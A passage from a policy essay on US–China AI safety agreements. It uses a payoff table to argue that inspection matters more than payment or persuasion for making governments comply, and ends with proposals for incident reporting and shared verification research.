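A government or foundation that wants a deeper agreement could pay for safety expertise in the other country, better verification, or inducements. The model of joining shows how these interact. As before, a government gains 20 from others' restraint and 30 from its own if the danger is real, and it loses 20 by complying. It now puts the probability that the danger is real at 0.3, and if inspectors catch it cheating, it loses both the others' restraint and any payment.

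| What others do | Value of complying | Value of cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | 6 | Signs and cheats |
| Pay it 10 | 5 | 16 | Signs and cheats |
| Inspect, with an 80 percent chance of catching it | −5 | 1.2 | Signs and cheats |
| Pay it 10 and inspect | 5 | 3.2 | Complies |
| Persuade it that the danger is 0.7 | 15 | 14 | Complies, just |

Paying a government without checking whether it complies only makes cheating more profitable. Inspection alone also fails, because the government does not think complying is worthwhile. Persuasion alone can work, but only if experts more than double the government's estimate of the danger, and even then the government would only narrowly favor complying. Other numbers would give different results, but payment makes cheating more profitable whenever it depends only on a signature.

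I doubt commercial inducements would achieve much between Washington and Beijing. The obvious one is chips, which the United States could sell in return for inspection, as nuclear suppliers once did with reactors. But Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, because it wants to build its own. A more advanced chip might tempt China, but Washington has just made those harder to get. Inducements should work better on smaller countries that host rented data centres, whose governments could agree to report the centres' very large customers.

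Building expertise abroad is cheap but slow. Outsiders cannot do it alone, because Chinese scientists who seemed to speak for an American foundation would lose whatever trust they have at home. Meetings in third countries and access to one another's tests would help these scientists form their own judgement, as the Soviet physicists did about decoys. A funder should not assume that the experts it supports will argue for restraint, or for the same restraint.

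Verification looks like the best use of new money, at least for limits on development, because without it no one can rely on payments or signatures. Engineers from both countries could also study it together without either government having to admit that the danger is real. The seismologists of 1959 ended up divided by nationality, but the technical work on test detection still helped show what a treaty could cover. AI agreements may need a similar distinction between what outsiders can check and what they cannot.

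Anyone who has only until the next summit should aim for something more modest than an inspection system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December, and no such system will be ready by then. Officials could still agree on what counts as an incident, who answers when the other government calls, and how soon a government has to report an incident after discovering it.
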